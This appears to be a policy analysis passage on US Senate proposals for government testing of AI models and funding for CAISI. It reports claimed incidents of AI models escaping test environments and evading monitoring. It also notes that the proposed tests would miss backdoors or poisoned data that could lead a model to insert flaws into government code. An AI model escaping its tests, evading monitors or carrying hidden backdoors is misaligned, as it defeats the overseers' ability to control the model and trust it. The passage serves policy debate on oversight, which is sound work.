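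The most detailed proposal from Congress is a letter that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, sent to the White House on 13 October. They were responding to what they called "tens of thousands of incidents" in which AI models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or took other unexpected actions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They want CAISI to develop measurable security standards, including for the environments in which companies train and test models. They also want CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test models themselves, alongside more testing by universities and outside companies.

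This would reduce the government's dependence on the companies it is checking. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that AI companies and auditors they choose currently do almost all the testing. The head of METR, one such auditor, told Congress that OpenAI tightly controls who can examine its unreleased models and that confidentiality agreements limit what auditors may publish.

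However, the tests that Johnson lists would look only for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for models that break rules or escape their test environments. They would not look for backdoors, poisoned data or foreign influence, so a model could pass all of them and still insert flaws into government code. Since the testers would already have access to the models, adding the missing checks would cost relatively little.

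Neither account of the letter includes a cost estimate. Funding CAISI at the level of its British counterpart would cost about $70 million more a year, around 1 per cent of what the federal government committed to AI contracts in 2026. No named person or group seems to have opposed the proposal publicly, but it conflicts with the administration's preference for voluntary testing. The administration says it has agreed on a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but it hasn't published the agreement. Companies could reasonably worry that giving more outsiders access to their models would create more possible routes for theft.

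The senators wrote again on 17 November, this time mainly about using AI to find and fix software flaws faster. The next day, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had not commented on that letter.

Other proposals would put the rules into law. A U.S. Senate letter (2026) sent in August asks for a public, statutory framework for evaluating frontier models, so that companies know what to expect. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's assurance and accountability rules into the next defence and intelligence bills and to fund independent evaluation. He also thinks Congress should decide the limits on military and intelligence uses of AI, which the dispute with Anthropic left unsettled. Opponents can reply that a statute is slow to pass and hard to change, while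 the technology changes every few months. Congress could allow for this by setting duties in law, such as government approval of changes to a model, and leaving the test methods to the agencies. A presidential memorandum is easier to update than a statute, but it is also easier to discard, and Biden's lasted only about 19 months.
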